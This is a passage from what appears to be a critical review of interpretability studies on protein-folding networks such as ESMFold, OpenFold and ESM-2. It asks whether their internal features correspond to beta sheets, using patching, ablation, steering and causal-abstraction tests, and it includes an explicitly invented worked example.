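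For now, the distance explanation is simpler and accounts for the results. The experiments are strong evidence that the networks fold proteins at least partly by using properties biologists would recognise, such as charge and distance. These are human concepts too, although they come from physics and chemistry rather than from descriptions of protein shape.

### How far the hairpin results extend

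A hairpin is the easiest beta structure to produce by changing a short stretch of the chain, because its two strands are next to each other in the chain and the whole structure fits within the 12 to 25 residues that Lu and colleagues studied. The strands of a larger sheet can come from distant parts of the protein, with helices between them. Lu and colleagues say such structures might need different mechanisms, so a sheet of five strands might not transfer in the same way.

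The helix-to-hairpin comparison also limits the conclusions. Lu and colleagues chose both shapes in advance from biologists' standard categories and tested when the network settles on one or the other. The same results could come from a network that distinguishes compact stretches from extended ones, or nearby contacts from distant ones, because hairpins and helices differ in both respects. A useful test would be to transplant structures that have no textbook name, such as irregular loops. If they transferred at the same blocks and about as often, the two stages would be a general property of how the trunk processes shape.

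Lu and colleagues use DSSP to decide which runs count as successes. They accept a hairpin if it has two consecutive strands of at least two residues each, joined by a loop of at most five. ChimeraX and SSDraw wouldn't draw a two-residue strand, so some successes could look like loops in a picture. The listed criteria also don't check that the two strands are bonded to each other. This matters little for the helical targets, which had no other strands to bond with. DSSP's loose cut-off for hydrogen bonds matters more in the distance experiment, because the intervention forces the two backbones together. Repeating the count with a stricter cut-off, or with SEGNO's backbone angles, would show how many of the hairpins are well formed.

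Lu and colleagues report that the altered structures also have low pLDDT, the network's own confidence score, and that some have colliding atoms or breaks in the chain. They tried inverse folding, which proposes a sequence for a given structure, but found no sequences that would fold into these shapes. Strong charge steering can even make a protein collapse in on itself, which they suggest might reflect the strength of the attraction or might happen because the activations are outside their normal range. In either case, the hairpins show what the network does in states that no real sequence may ever produce.

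Lu and colleagues turned recycling off, although they found that predictions for proteins of more than 100 residues kept improving over several passes. The patching targets had 100 to 400 residues. With recycling on, a later pass might repair a patched region or make the hairpin more stable, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

Changing the input avoids unnatural internal states, since every run starts from an ordinary sequence. CAAT, a mutation study of AlphaFold, found sparse patterns of residues that determine which conformation the network predicts. Such results identify which parts of the input matter, but not what the network computes from them. A few decisive residues could affect the prediction through charge, distance or a feature for a whole strand.

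### Removing single components

A more direct test of the fourth claim would be to remove a component that responds to sheets and check whether the sheets disappear from the predicted structure. None of the studies discussed here includes exactly this experiment, but two groups have removed components found by sparse autoencoders.

Setlur and colleagues reduced the activity of component 373 in layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2. This component is active where a residue's neighbours in space tend to be far away along the chain. ESM-2 doesn't predict coordinates, so they examined its predicted contacts. In the 20 proteins that activated the component most, they reduced its activity in 11 steps, from no change to complete removal. The predicted contacts changed steadily with each step, but the direction of the change is less clear. The main text describes fewer contacts between residues 13 to 48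 places apart, while a figure caption describes contacts 25 to 48 places apart as becoming more likely.

In a larger test, Setlur and colleagues removed 200 components across 947 proteins. As controls, they removed other components that were active about as often. For a significant share of the 200, the geometric property that best predicted the component's activity changed more than it did in the controls. The experiment, which they call preliminary, suggests that some components linked to geometry affect predicted contacts, but it has no separate result for strands.

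Liu and colleagues tested the links they had found between components in different blocks of ESMFold's trunk. For each link, they removed the earlier component wherever it was active and measured the change in the later one. Any large enough disturbance would change the later component somewhat, so they compared the removal with an artificial change that was the same size and equally aligned with the direction the later component reads.

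| | Sequence representation | Pair representation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,063 | 1,129 |
| Effect on the later component, relative to the control | 1.42 times | 1.64 times |
| Cases in which the removal had the larger effect | 62% | 88% |
| Effect on predicted distances, relative to the control | 3.70 times | 1.81 times |

The ratios rise to 56.6 for the sequence representation and 31.7 for the pairs if the control matches only the size of the change and not its aim. The lower figures are fairer, and they are modest. In the sequence representation, the artificial change had at least as large an effect as the real one in more than a third of cases, so many individual links may not be real even though the links are real on average.

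These tests also measure effects on another component or on predicted distances, and a small change in distances doesn't necessarily alter the fold. Liu and colleagues report that removing any single component leaves the folding output consistent, and conclude that many components share the influence on it. If every sheet depended on one component of the trunk, removing that component should have changed the output.

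This is evidence against a single indispensable sheet component, but ESMFold could still use sheet features. It might have many components that respond to strands, and the others could compensate when one is removed, as Freiesleben's 37 airplane units might. Each removal also affects only one block, so the trunk's other blocks could restore the information. Liu and colleagues had already grouped the pair components that a language model labelled as sheet or strand. A much better test would be to remove the whole group at several blocks and compare the result with removing a random group of the same size. If sheets disappeared while helices remained, the network would be using something in that group to build sheets.

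### Turning strands up and down

Instead of removing a component, a researcher can strengthen it and see whether more strands appear. In a related experiment, Parsan and colleagues took a component of ESM-2 that tracks how water-repelling a residue is and steered it downwards in the final layer. They gave ESMFold the unchanged sequence of myoglobin. Compared with the prediction without steering, the surface area exposed to water rose by 31.5%, and the backbone moved by an average of 2.76 Å. The exposed area was expected to rise, because water-attracting residues tend to be on the surface. But myoglobin is only one protein and consists almost entirely of helices, so the result doesn't show whether the network uses sheets. Parsan and colleagues add that a supervised probe might have produced the same effect.

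In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) did steer a network towards strands. The network was RFdiffusion, which designs new protein backbones by starting from noise and removing it in steps. RFdiffusion isn't given a sequence to fold, so no particular structure is the right answer. They removed its blocks one at a time and found that it could no longer make alpha helices without one of them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on that block's activations.

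To choose components for steering, they trained two classifiers on the autoencoder's components, one to recognise helix residues and the other to recognise strand residues. They kept the components with large weights of opposite sign in the two classifiers. To steer towards strands, they multiplied the activity of components that favoured strands by 1 + λ and the activity of components that opposed strands by 1 − λ. They changed only residues that the strand classifier didn't already recognise as strand, and used STRIDE to label the finished backbones.

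Szymczak and colleagues report that the share of the chosen structure rose steadily as λ increased, while the other structures became less common. For moderate values, the backbones remained about as similar to natural proteins as before. They adjusted the natural proteins to have the same ratio of helices to strands, so that a backbone wouldn't score badly just for having more strands. When λ was above 0.4 in either direction, fewer designs succeeded and some structures collapsed. At 0.4, the favoured components have 1.4 times their normal activity and the opposed ones have 0.6 times.

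A set of components can raise strand content with little harm, up to a point, but it is less clear that any of them is specific to strands. The selection rule keeps only components that count towards one structure and against the other, which describes a scale from helix to strand. It would discard a component that responded to strands but had no weight in the helix classifier. Szymczak and colleagues observe that the same components often control both structures in opposite directions, but their selection rule makes this result likely.

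The steering formula multiplies each component's activity, so it can't activate a component whose activity is zero. Szymczak and colleagues steer only residues that don't yet look like strands, where many components that favour strands may be inactive. If so, most of the effect would come from weakening the components that favour helices, and the backbone could become a strand because it was no longer a helix. Strengthening the strand components and weakening the helix components in separate runs would show how much each contributes.

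## Why networks and biologists might arrive at the same features

Steering ESMFold towards opposite charges or shorter distances changes its predictions in ways a biologist would expect, although nobody trained it on a list of biological concepts. Agreement of this kind could come about in at least four ways:

- Physics: beta sheets are so regular and so common that any accurate predictor has to find them.
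- Inherited labels: people had already put secondary structure into the training data, and the network picked it up from there.
- Architecture: the designers gave the network a table for relations between residues, so it stores relations between residues.
- Memory: the network has stored pieces of known proteins, and many of those pieces contain sheets.

All four explanations could be partly true, but they differ in how far a match should extend to other networks and proteins. If physics is responsible, a network with a different design and different training data should also learn beta sheets. A network that relies on memory may do well on strands from protein families it saw in training and badly on others.

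### Sheets as a regularity

The argument from physics is that sheets appear even in proteins with no common ancestor, because the backbone can form hydrogen bonds in only a few repeating patterns. A network with limited capacity reduces its loss more by learning sheets once than by learning them separately for each protein family. If the argument is right, a network should be able to learn sheets from few examples and predict them in folds it has never seen.

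Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained OpenFold from scratch and ran DSSP on its predictions at many points during training. The network learned alpha helices first, then sheets, then the rarer shapes. This order roughly matches how common the shapes are, so it may show only that networks learn common things first.

The F1 score for strands levelled off hundreds of training steps after GDT-TS, a measure of overall agreement with the true structure, so by these scores the overall fold came before the sheets. One would expect the reverse if the network assembled folds from ready-made strands. But DSSP labels a strand only when the atoms are placed precisely, and Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the network may have learned aspects of secondary structure before DSSP could detect them. Even with DSSP's loose cut-off for hydrogen bonds, an error of little more than 2 Å in their length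 can remove the strand label from two stretches of chain that already lie side by side.

Other measurements fit this reading. After 1,000 training steps, fragments of ten residues scored above 50 on GDT-TS, while whole proteins scored below 10. The network had learned much about the local shape of the chain before it could put the parts together. It also predicted sheets with few strands accurately before those with many, although the number of strands made almost no difference to accuracy by the end of training.

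In a second experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues left whole categories of protein structure out of the training set. They took the categories from CATH, a catalogue that sorts protein domains by class (such as mainly helix or mainly strand), then architecture, then topology, which is close to what biologists call a fold. They trained a new network on each reduced set for about 7,000 steps. The scores below are average LDDTs on nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, a continuously updated benchmark.

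| Training set | LDDT |
|---|---|
| All topologies except 100 held out | 0.806 |
| 10% of these topologies | 0.678 |
| 5% of these topologies | 0.567 |
| Mainly helical proteins only | 0.689 |
| Mainly strand proteins only | 0.713 |

The mainly helical set contained 15,400 protein chains. A random sample of 10,000 was enough to exceed 0.81, so the lower score must come from the kind of chain in the set and not from their number. Even so, the helix-trained network recovered 73.7% of strand residues, compared with 88.7% for the strand-trained network, and the F1 scores were 0.766 and 0.856. (The same table has an error somewhere in its figures for coil. It gives a recall of 0.507 and an F1 of about 0.80, but that recall limits F1 to 0.67 even with perfect precision. The strand figures are at least possible.)

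The helix-trained network did worse on TMED1, a human protein domain made almost entirely of sheets. It put a small helix where none belongs and didn't form proper sheets. Ahdritz and colleagues say some sheet regions had about the right shape, but their atoms were placed too imprecisely for DSSP to classify them as sheets. They name the largely helical protein Lsi1 there, but presumably mean TMED1.

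These results count against a simple version of the memory explanation, because a network trained on very few sheets can't be retrieving whole sheets from known folds. The training data still included some sheets, since mainly helical proteins contain some. Each test protein's alignment also gives the network some information about contacts.

For the same reason, the results do little to show that the network has a feature for sheets. If hints about contacts and general rules about the backbone are almost enough to produce sheets, the network doesn't need a component that represents them. Physics makes it nearly inevitable that an accurate predictor will output sheets, but that is the weakest of the five claims, and it leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to them.

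### Has AlphaFold2 learned an energy function?

A protein usually settles into a shape with low free energy. To predict that shape from physics, a program needs a way to score candidate structures and a way to search through a vast number of them. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) propose that AlphaFold2 has learned how to score structures. In their account, the alignment solves the search problem by bringing the network close to the right structure, and the later layers then refine that structure by lowering its energy. By "energy" they mean a function that is lowest near the true structure and tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a shape, rather than a thermodynamic quantity.

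To test this, they took the alignment away. They gave AlphaFold2 a protein's sequence and, in place of a template, a decoy, which is a candidate structure that may be good or bad. They blanked out the decoy's amino acids and removed its side chains except for the first atom, called Cβ, so that the template could not reveal the sequence it came from. Each decoy then received the score

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output)

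where pTM is the network's own estimate of its overall accuracy. The last factor is the TM-score between the decoy and the network's output, and it lowers the score when the network has moved away from the decoy.

The test set had 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between AlphaFold2's score for a decoy and the decoy's true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the modelling program Rosetta. When AlphaFold2 had to predict these proteins' structures with neither a template nor an alignment, its average TM-score was only 0.41, so it could rank structures well even when it couldn't predict them well. The score also beat every method entered in the corresponding CASP14 contest, on a fresh set of test proteins.

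In *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics* (2022), a commentary on this work, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani conclude that the way AlphaFold2 predicts folding reflects the physical interactions between amino acids. The experiment doesn't quite establish that. A network could rank decoys well because it has learned how atoms interact or what structures in the Protein Data Bank tend to look like, and real structures would score well in either case.

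Ahdritz and colleagues tested decoy ranking on 28 of the same proteins at successive stages of OpenFold's training, and found that this ability develops slowly. Their briefly trained networks produced sheets without having acquired it, so a network doesn't need a mature energy function to form a sheet.

*Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information* (Gut and Lemmin, 2024) supports the idea of a learned energy function but reports limits to it. Gut and Lemmin gave AlphaFold2 a single sequence and a template with a perfectly correct backbone. Without Cβ atoms in the template, the average TM-score of the output was 0.41. When they placed the Cβ atoms with a simple rule based on the backbone, the average rose to 0.98. The rule added no information about the protein, so a physical score for the backbone should not have changed much. The low TM-score may instead come from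 the input, because AlphaFold2 receives a template's shape largely as a table of distances between Cβ atoms.

They also damaged templates to see what the network could repair:

| Damage to the template | TM-score before | TM-score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts (standard deviation 1 Å) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| All atoms flattened onto a plane | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| All atoms flattened onto a line | not given here | 0.44 |

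For the random shifts, the larger improvement was in LDDT, which rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Gut and Lemmin conclude that the learned function works best for local interactions. Facing residues in a sheet are close in space, so a local function could judge whether two strands fit together well, but it would be less helpful for finding which strands belong next to each other. When they tested side-chain placement, they found no systematic difference between types of secondary structure, including strands.

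### Labels that people put in

If a model's designers supply secondary structure during training, finding it inside the model is unsurprising. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in the 2018 CASP contest, learned to predict secondary structure as a side task while learning to predict distances. ESM3, a later relative of ESM-2, takes secondary structure as one of its inputs and learns to fill in the hidden parts. A beta-strand component in either model would therefore be little evidence of what networks learn without being given secondary structure. AlphaFold2, OpenFold, ESM-2 and ESMFold have no secondary structure target.

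Secondary structure could still reach these networks through the coordinates. Experimental data rarely fix the position of every atom, so crystallographers adjust a model until it fits both the data and known bond lengths and angles. When the data are poor, refinement programs can also hold the hydrogen bonds of helices and sheets close to their ideal lengths. The coordinates then reflect a person's or program's decision about where the sheet is. This might push a network's strand feature towards the crystallographer's boundaries, particularly at the ragged ends of strands. It can't explain why the training data contain sheets at all, since sheets are visible in high-resolution data without these restraints.

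Some networks also train on structures predicted by other networks. Ahdritz and colleagues trained the full OpenFold on about 132,000 distinct experimental structures and 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold2. The predictions made up about three quarters of the samples in the first and longest phase of training. ESMFold and Boltz-1 also trained partly on AlphaFold2's predictions. If AlphaFold2 makes its sheets a little too regular, all three networks learned from sheets with that fault. Ahdritz and colleagues left the predictions out when they trained on small random samples, to avoid leakage.

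### A table built for pairs

The pair representation's triangle updates, and a training loss that rewards making distances readable from it, are enough to explain why researchers find distances and contacts there. ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 all have a pair representation, so comparing them can't show whether these features are necessary for predicting protein structure or are a result of that shared design.

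The pair representation gives a reason to expect relations between residues in a form that a linear probe can read. It explains less about which relations the network stores, because it could hold the packing of two helices as easily as the pairing of two strands. A network can also learn contacts without a pair representation. ESM-2 has none, and Rao and colleagues read contacts from the attention weights of an earlier model in the same series. Those weights do form a table of pairs, although nobody trained them to hold distances.

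SimpleFold, which Apple released in 2025, is a more informative comparison because it has no explicit pair representation. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review, describes it as a generative model that has a simpler architecture than AlphaFold and uses no alignments. Lu and colleagues leave open whether a network of this type also deals with chemistry first and geometry later. If SimpleFold is accurate, its output has to contain sheets, but any information about which strands are paired would have to be in the vectors for single residues or in the attention weights. If researchers could read pairing from those about as well as from ESMFold's pair representation, architecture would be a poor explanation for why ESMFold encodes pairing. If they could find only extended stretches, the pairing information in ESMFold would look more like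 a product of its pair representation.

### Stored pieces of proteins

A language model might predict that two stretches of chain are in contact because its training data included many relatives of both. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) compared three explanations of how ESM-2 predicts contacts. The model could have learned the physics of folding, stored separate statistics for each protein family, or stored statistics for pairs of short motifs that many families share.

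Zhang and colleagues tested the physical account with isoforms, which are variants of a protein made from the same gene. In 18 of these, a piece is missing from the middle of a folded region, and the remainder probably can't fold normally. One variant of human myoglobin lacks the first two helices. ESMFold, OmegaFold (another network that uses a language model) and AlphaFold2 all predicted that the rest keeps the shape it has in complete myoglobin, with backbone deviations of 0.81, 1.01 and 0.49 Å. This would leave a groove lined with oily residues open to the water, which is physically unlikely. The predictions are probably wrong, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has determined these isoforms' structures by experiment.

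To see what ESM-2 has stored, researchers changed each residue of a protein to each of the 20 amino acids and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every other position. In the hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK, for example, they would change the glutamate at position 5 to a lysine and see whether the predictions at position 8 changed. This gives a 20 × 20 block of numbers for each pair of positions, and large values suggest that the pair is in contact. The method uses no structures or probes. Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top-ranked long-range pairs were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard method that infers the same kind of numbers from an alignment. The two sets of numbers were also more alike for larger versions of ESM-2, up to a point.

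Zhang and colleagues next tested how much of the protein ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They hid the whole sequence except for two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, then revealed more residues and checked whether the model predicted the contact again. Recovering half of the contacts took about 16 extra residues beside each segment when the segments were close together on the chain, and 30 when they were more than 100 positions apart. Revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing random residues for the close segments, and about two and a half times as effective for the distant ones.

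The contacts often returned suddenly. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, the model showed no sign of a contact between two helices when given 13 extra residues on each side, but recovered it fully when given 14. Adding a single residue restored more than half the full signal in 82% of the close segments whose contacts returned. The model seems to be recognizing a stored motif, since predictions based on a general rule about which strands or helices pair up should become more confident gradually. However, the part of ESM-2 that outputs contacts could turn a gradual change inside the model into a sudden one.

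A rough count of parameters shows why motifs would be an economical thing to store. For 20,000 families with 256 positions each, a full table of amino acid preferences for every pair of positions would need

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 400 ≈ 261 billion numbers

If each position has only four important partners, this falls to

20,000 × (256 × 4 / 2) × 400 ≈ 4 billion numbers

ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters, which is the same order of magnitude. Motifs shared between families would reduce the total further. The count makes storage plausible, but it doesn't show that ESM-2 uses its parameters this way.

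The contacts that probes decode from ESM-2 may therefore come from a very large collection of remembered pairs. A probe for strand pairing would combine the results from all of them, as it would in the imaginary network with 200 strand detectors, so it could score highly even if the network had no general concept of a strand. Such a collection would also be consistent with the narrow, family-specific components that sparse autoencoders often find.

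Zhang and colleagues chose proteins with more than 1,000 related sequences, where memory should work best. They accept that the model may recognise whole folds as well as motifs. They also studied only the language model, so ESMFold's trunk could still apply general geometric rules to the contacts it receives.

There is some evidence of memorization in folding networks too, from work on fold-switching proteins, which can rearrange their secondary structure in response to changes in the cell. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) examined whether AlphaFold2 predicts the alternative folds from principles or because they were in its training set. They used CFold, a version of the AlphaFold2 network that Bryant and Noé had retrained without the alternative structures. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the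 boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, CFold correctly predicted 57% of alternative structures overall, mostly those that involve small or moderate movements, but failed systematically on fold switchers whose second fold was missing from its training set.

This is compatible with the OpenFold results. A network can learn to build sheets from few examples and still rely on memorization to predict that a particular stretch of sequence, which usually forms another structure, can also form a sheet.

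### What agreement between networks adds

Lu and colleagues also compared the pair representations of the three networks directly. One measure, centred kernel alignment, tests whether residue pairs with similar vectors in one network also have similar vectors in another, with 1 for a perfect match. In the middle and late blocks, it was above 0.8 between ESMFold and OpenFold, and above 0.7 between the best-matched blocks of ESMFold and Boltz-1.

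They then fitted a translation from one network's vectors to another's. The translation rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, rotates them, and scales them to fit the other network. On test data, translating into ESMFold's vectors gave an R² of about 0.9 from OpenFold's and 0.75 from Boltz-1's. The translation failed when they shuffled which residue pairs were matched between the networks.

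Finally, they patched translated vectors into ESMFold. Vectors from OpenFold transferred the donor's shape in about 15% of cases at the best block, and vectors from Boltz-1 in about 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. The patches worked only in late blocks. Results were similar in all six directions between the three networks. This is better evidence than similarity alone, because ESMFold's later blocks and structure module can use what the other networks computed.

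The networks could share little more than distances. Any two accurate networks must represent nearly the same distances for the same protein, and distances alone could explain the transferred hairpins. A high R² is also weak evidence that the networks share rare features. A protein of 200 residues has 19,900 residue pairs. A sheet of five strands, with about five facing pairs between each strand and the next, accounts for about 20 of them, or 0.1%. A feature active only on those pairs would contribute so little to the total variation that the translation could lose it completely and still reach an R² of 0.9.

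Lu and colleagues connect their results to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained on similar data converge on similar representations. The main reason to be cautious about the networks' agreement is that all three learned from the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold2's predictions. Their designs also descend from AlphaFold's. They would therefore be likely to agree even if their shared features were accidents of that data and design.

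Suppose we start with even odds that a feature is one any good predictor would need. If it is, the networks agree with a probability of 0.95. If it isn't, their common background still makes them agree with a probability of 0.80. Seeing them agree then raises the 50% to only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

If networks had so little in common that the probability of accidental agreement was 10%, the same observation would raise the probability that their agreement wasn't accidental to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the networks' independence matters more than how closely they match. Two reduced versions of OpenFold are closer to being independent than the three networks Lu and colleagues compared, since one was trained on mainly helical proteins and the other on mainly strand proteins. They still share an architecture, but if their pair representations encoded strand pairing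 in the same way, overlapping training structures would be a much less likely explanation.

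## How to test whether a network's features are the human ones

The fifth claim is that the feature has the same boundaries and role as the human concept, and that no rival description fits it better. Even if several accurate networks share a feature that responds to beta sheets, it might instead track extended stretches of chain in all of them. Rival descriptions agree on most residues of most proteins, so testing this claim requires cases where they differ.

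### Comparing rival descriptions

A researcher can take one component, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, and record its activity on every residue of a few thousand proteins. She then fits several models of that activity. Each model sees only one description of a residue:

- DSSP's label;
- the backbone angles φ and ψ of the residue and its neighbours;
- the distances from the residue to the rest of the chain;
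- the amino acids at and around the residue;
- the protein's family, and the residue's position in the family's alignment.

She compares the share of variance (R²) that each model explains on new proteins. Some of these proteins should come from families in the training set and others from new families. In a familiar family, a strand is nearly always at the same place in the alignment, so alignment position could predict even a general strand component. In a new family, alignment position gives no basis for prediction. A general component should still correlate with strands there, while a detector for one family's strands should not.

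The comparison between DSSP and geometry is lopsided. DSSP computes its labels from coordinates, so a flexible model that sees enough geometry can reproduce them, and a narrow win for geometry means little. It is more informative to ask what each description adds to the other:

- gain from angles = R²(angles and DSSP) − R²(DSSP)
- gain from DSSP = R²(angles and DSSP) − R²(angles)

If the component represents DSSP's strand category, it should be equally active on flat and twisted strands, so adding the backbone angles to the DSSP label should barely improve a prediction of its activity. If the component instead tracks the shape of the chain, and strands can merely be decoded from it, the angles should improve the prediction a lot, and the DSSP label should add almost nothing to them.

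Setlur and colleagues come closest to running this test on proteins, because they compared each component of ESM-2 with several descriptions. They did not include DSSP's labels, and they did not test all the descriptions in the same way, so the descriptions cannot be ranked by score. The geometric model also represents amino acids only by broad group, and one group contains both valine, which tends to occur in strands, and alanine, which tends to occur in helices.

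### Boundary cases

An average over all residues mostly reflects easy ones, such as those in the middle of a regular strand. Researchers can learn more from cases where the descriptions disagree, including residues that assignment programs label differently.

| Case | Component follows DSSP's strands | Component follows extended shape | Component follows amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended stretch with no partner | inactive | active | depends on the sequence |
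| Helix-like residue in a beta bulge | active | inactive | depends on the sequence |
| Same short sequence, a helix in one protein and a strand in another | active in the strand only | active in the strand only | same activity in both |

Biochemists have designed an eleven-residue sequence that folds as a helix at one site in a domain of protein G and as a strand at another. Both versions of the domain belong to the same family, so neither the eleven amino acids nor the family can explain a difference in a feature's activity between the two sites, though position within the domain still could.

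Fold-switching proteins allow a similar comparison with a single sequence. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH forms a pair of helices in one state and a small beta barrel in another. ESMFold normally returns one structure per sequence, so the researcher should compare the component's activity with the structure predicted in the same run. If ESMFold predicts helices while the supposed strand component is active, it may encode the alternative fold or have little influence on the output.

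DSSP's energy cut-off of −0.5 kcal/mol allows a finer test. The researcher can plot a component's activity against the energy of the hydrogen bond that decides a residue's label. If the component reproduced DSSP exactly, its activity would jump at the cut-off. A component without a jump could still represent physical pairing, and few biologists would consider the missing jump a flaw.

Many disputed residues are at the ends of strands, where the network's confidence score (pLDDT) may also be lower. The researcher should therefore compare residues with similar pLDDT. Otherwise she could mistake a drop in this score for a boundary of the feature.

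None of the protein studies discussed so far reports a component's activity separately for these cases. Liu and colleagues used similar logic by comparing parallel and antiparallel strands at equal distances, but they tested a probe that combined many components.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

A component could pass both tests without affecting the predicted structure. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a human-understandable algorithm correctly describes what a network computes. Its main experiment is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this as running a model on a "base" input while fixing some internal variables at the values they would have for a different "source" input.

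*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with addition. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds the first two of three numbers and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should give

4 + 5 + 3 = 12

If the layer holds only the first number, the answer should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The researcher predicts 12 in advance, so an answer of 9 counts against her hypothesis even though the swap had an effect. Hairpin patching showed that a region of activations can carry a hairpin, but it transferred too much at once to show which property was responsible.

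For a supposed strand component, the researcher would change only that component's activity along a short stretch of chain. She could make three swaps:

| Swap | Component means "strand in a sheet" | Component means "extended stretch" | Sheet is decodable but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strand gets the activity of a strand from an unrelated family | no change | no change | no change |
| A strand gets the activity of a helix | strand lost | strand lost | no change |
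| A loop beside a sheet gets the activity of a strand | loop straightens and bonds to the sheet | loop straightens only | no change |

In all three swaps, helices elsewhere in the protein should stay where they are. If they unravel too, the swap has probably caused general damage.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. The score needs a baseline, because if the algorithm predicts "no change" for 80 of 100 swaps, a component with no effect on the output scores 80%.

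The researcher should also decide before the test which activations to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for finding the directions in a layer that best fit the proposed algorithm. The search needs to limit how complex the mapping between network and algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a search without this limit can match any network to any algorithm. An algorithm with a variable for sheets and one without could then both pass.

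Most studies allow only linear mappings between a network's activations and human-defined features. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear mappings too permissive, while others consider them too restrictive. Small networks that learned to repeat sequences are a clear example of non-linear representation, but the paper reports no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. A researcher who tests one component chosen in advance avoids searching for a mapping, but could miss a beta-sheet variable spread over several components.

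*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied interchange interventions to Alpaca, a language model. The protein studies discussed so far patch and remove parts of networks but don't score the results against an explicit algorithm of this kind.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a component of ESMFold's sequence representation that seems to detect beta strands, and she calls it K. The numbers in this example are invented.

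Her test set has 100,000 residues, and DSSP labels 20,000 of them as strand. K is active on 22,000 residues, including 18,000 of the strand residues. Its precision is 0.82, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.86, well above the 0.5 that InterPLM requires for a match. She treats K as either on or off and compares the rival descriptions:

| Description | R², familiar families | R², new families |
|---|---|---|
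| DSSP label | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Backbone angles | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Distances to the rest of the chain | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Amino acids at and around the residue | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Family and position in its alignment | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Angles and DSSP together | 0.86 | 0.85 |

K matches DSSP equally well in new and familiar families, which is evidence against splitting by family. In new families, adding the angles to DSSP gains 0.18, while adding DSSP to the angles gains only 0.01. K therefore seems to track the shape of the chain.

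The boundary cases are consistent with this. K is active on 3,500 of the 4,000 residues in extended stretches with no partner, and these make up most of its apparent false positives. It is active on only 150 of the 1,000 strand residues in bulges with helix-like angles, compared with 17,850 of the other 19,000 strand residues. She also finds 200 short sequences that form a strand in one protein and a helix in another. For 170 of them, K is active only in the strand, so it isn't responding to the amino acids alone.

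She then makes 100 swaps of each kind:

- With the activity of an unrelated strand, 91 strands stay as they were.
- With the activity of a helix, 70 strands disappear.
- With the activity of a strand, 61 loops straighten without bonding to the sheet, 8 straighten and bond, and 31 do not change.

The interchange intervention accuracy is

- (91 + 70 + 8) / 300 ≈ 56% for "strand in a sheet"
- (91 + 70 + 61) / 300 = 74% for "extended stretch"

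A component with no effect would score 33% on either description, because both predict no change only for the swap between strands. K therefore affects the fold, and the results for loops show that it mainly straightens the chain.

The verdict is cross-cutting, because K includes unpaired stretches that DSSP leaves out and omits bulge residues that DSSP includes. If K had stayed active in the bulges, the verdict would have been merging. But SEGNO's boundaries are much the same as K's, so K might have been close to a match if the researcher had chosen that definition. She should therefore state her definition before she looks at the results, or she could call almost any component of this kind a success.

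### Descriptions nobody has listed

In the example, the researcher identifies the best description on their list, but the feature's real description may not be on it. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Before 1951, nobody could have compared a component with the pleated sheet, because Pauling and Corey had not yet proposed it.

Unexplained variance is a partial warning that the researcher's list is incomplete. The best model of K leaves 15% of its variance unexplained in new families, but some of that may be noise from the autoencoder. She can estimate the noise by training a second autoencoder from different starting weights and finding the component most like K. If that component predicts 95% of K's variance, her list is missing something reproducible, but if it predicts only 86%, little reproducible variance is left to explain.

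Even a perfect score would not rule out a rival description that the researcher hasn't listed, because two descriptions can match on every natural protein. Designed proteins can distinguish some of these pairs, but she can only design them to test descriptions she has already thought of. Each test also covers only one component, so even if K fails, ESMFold could still represent sheets in a pattern spread over many components.

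### Planting features in a small network

Explanation methods might seem to find familiar features in a network whether or not it has them. Testing the methods on ESMFold alone can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows which features ESMFold has learned. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) point out in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* that there is no ground truth for a model's actual decision process, and that different explanation methods may conflict.

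A researcher can create a ground truth by inventing artificial chains, for example with these rules:

- a run of four particular letters winds the chain into a coil;
- two stretches with matching letters lie side by side;
- a stretch bends by 30 degrees if an odd number of charged letters come before it.

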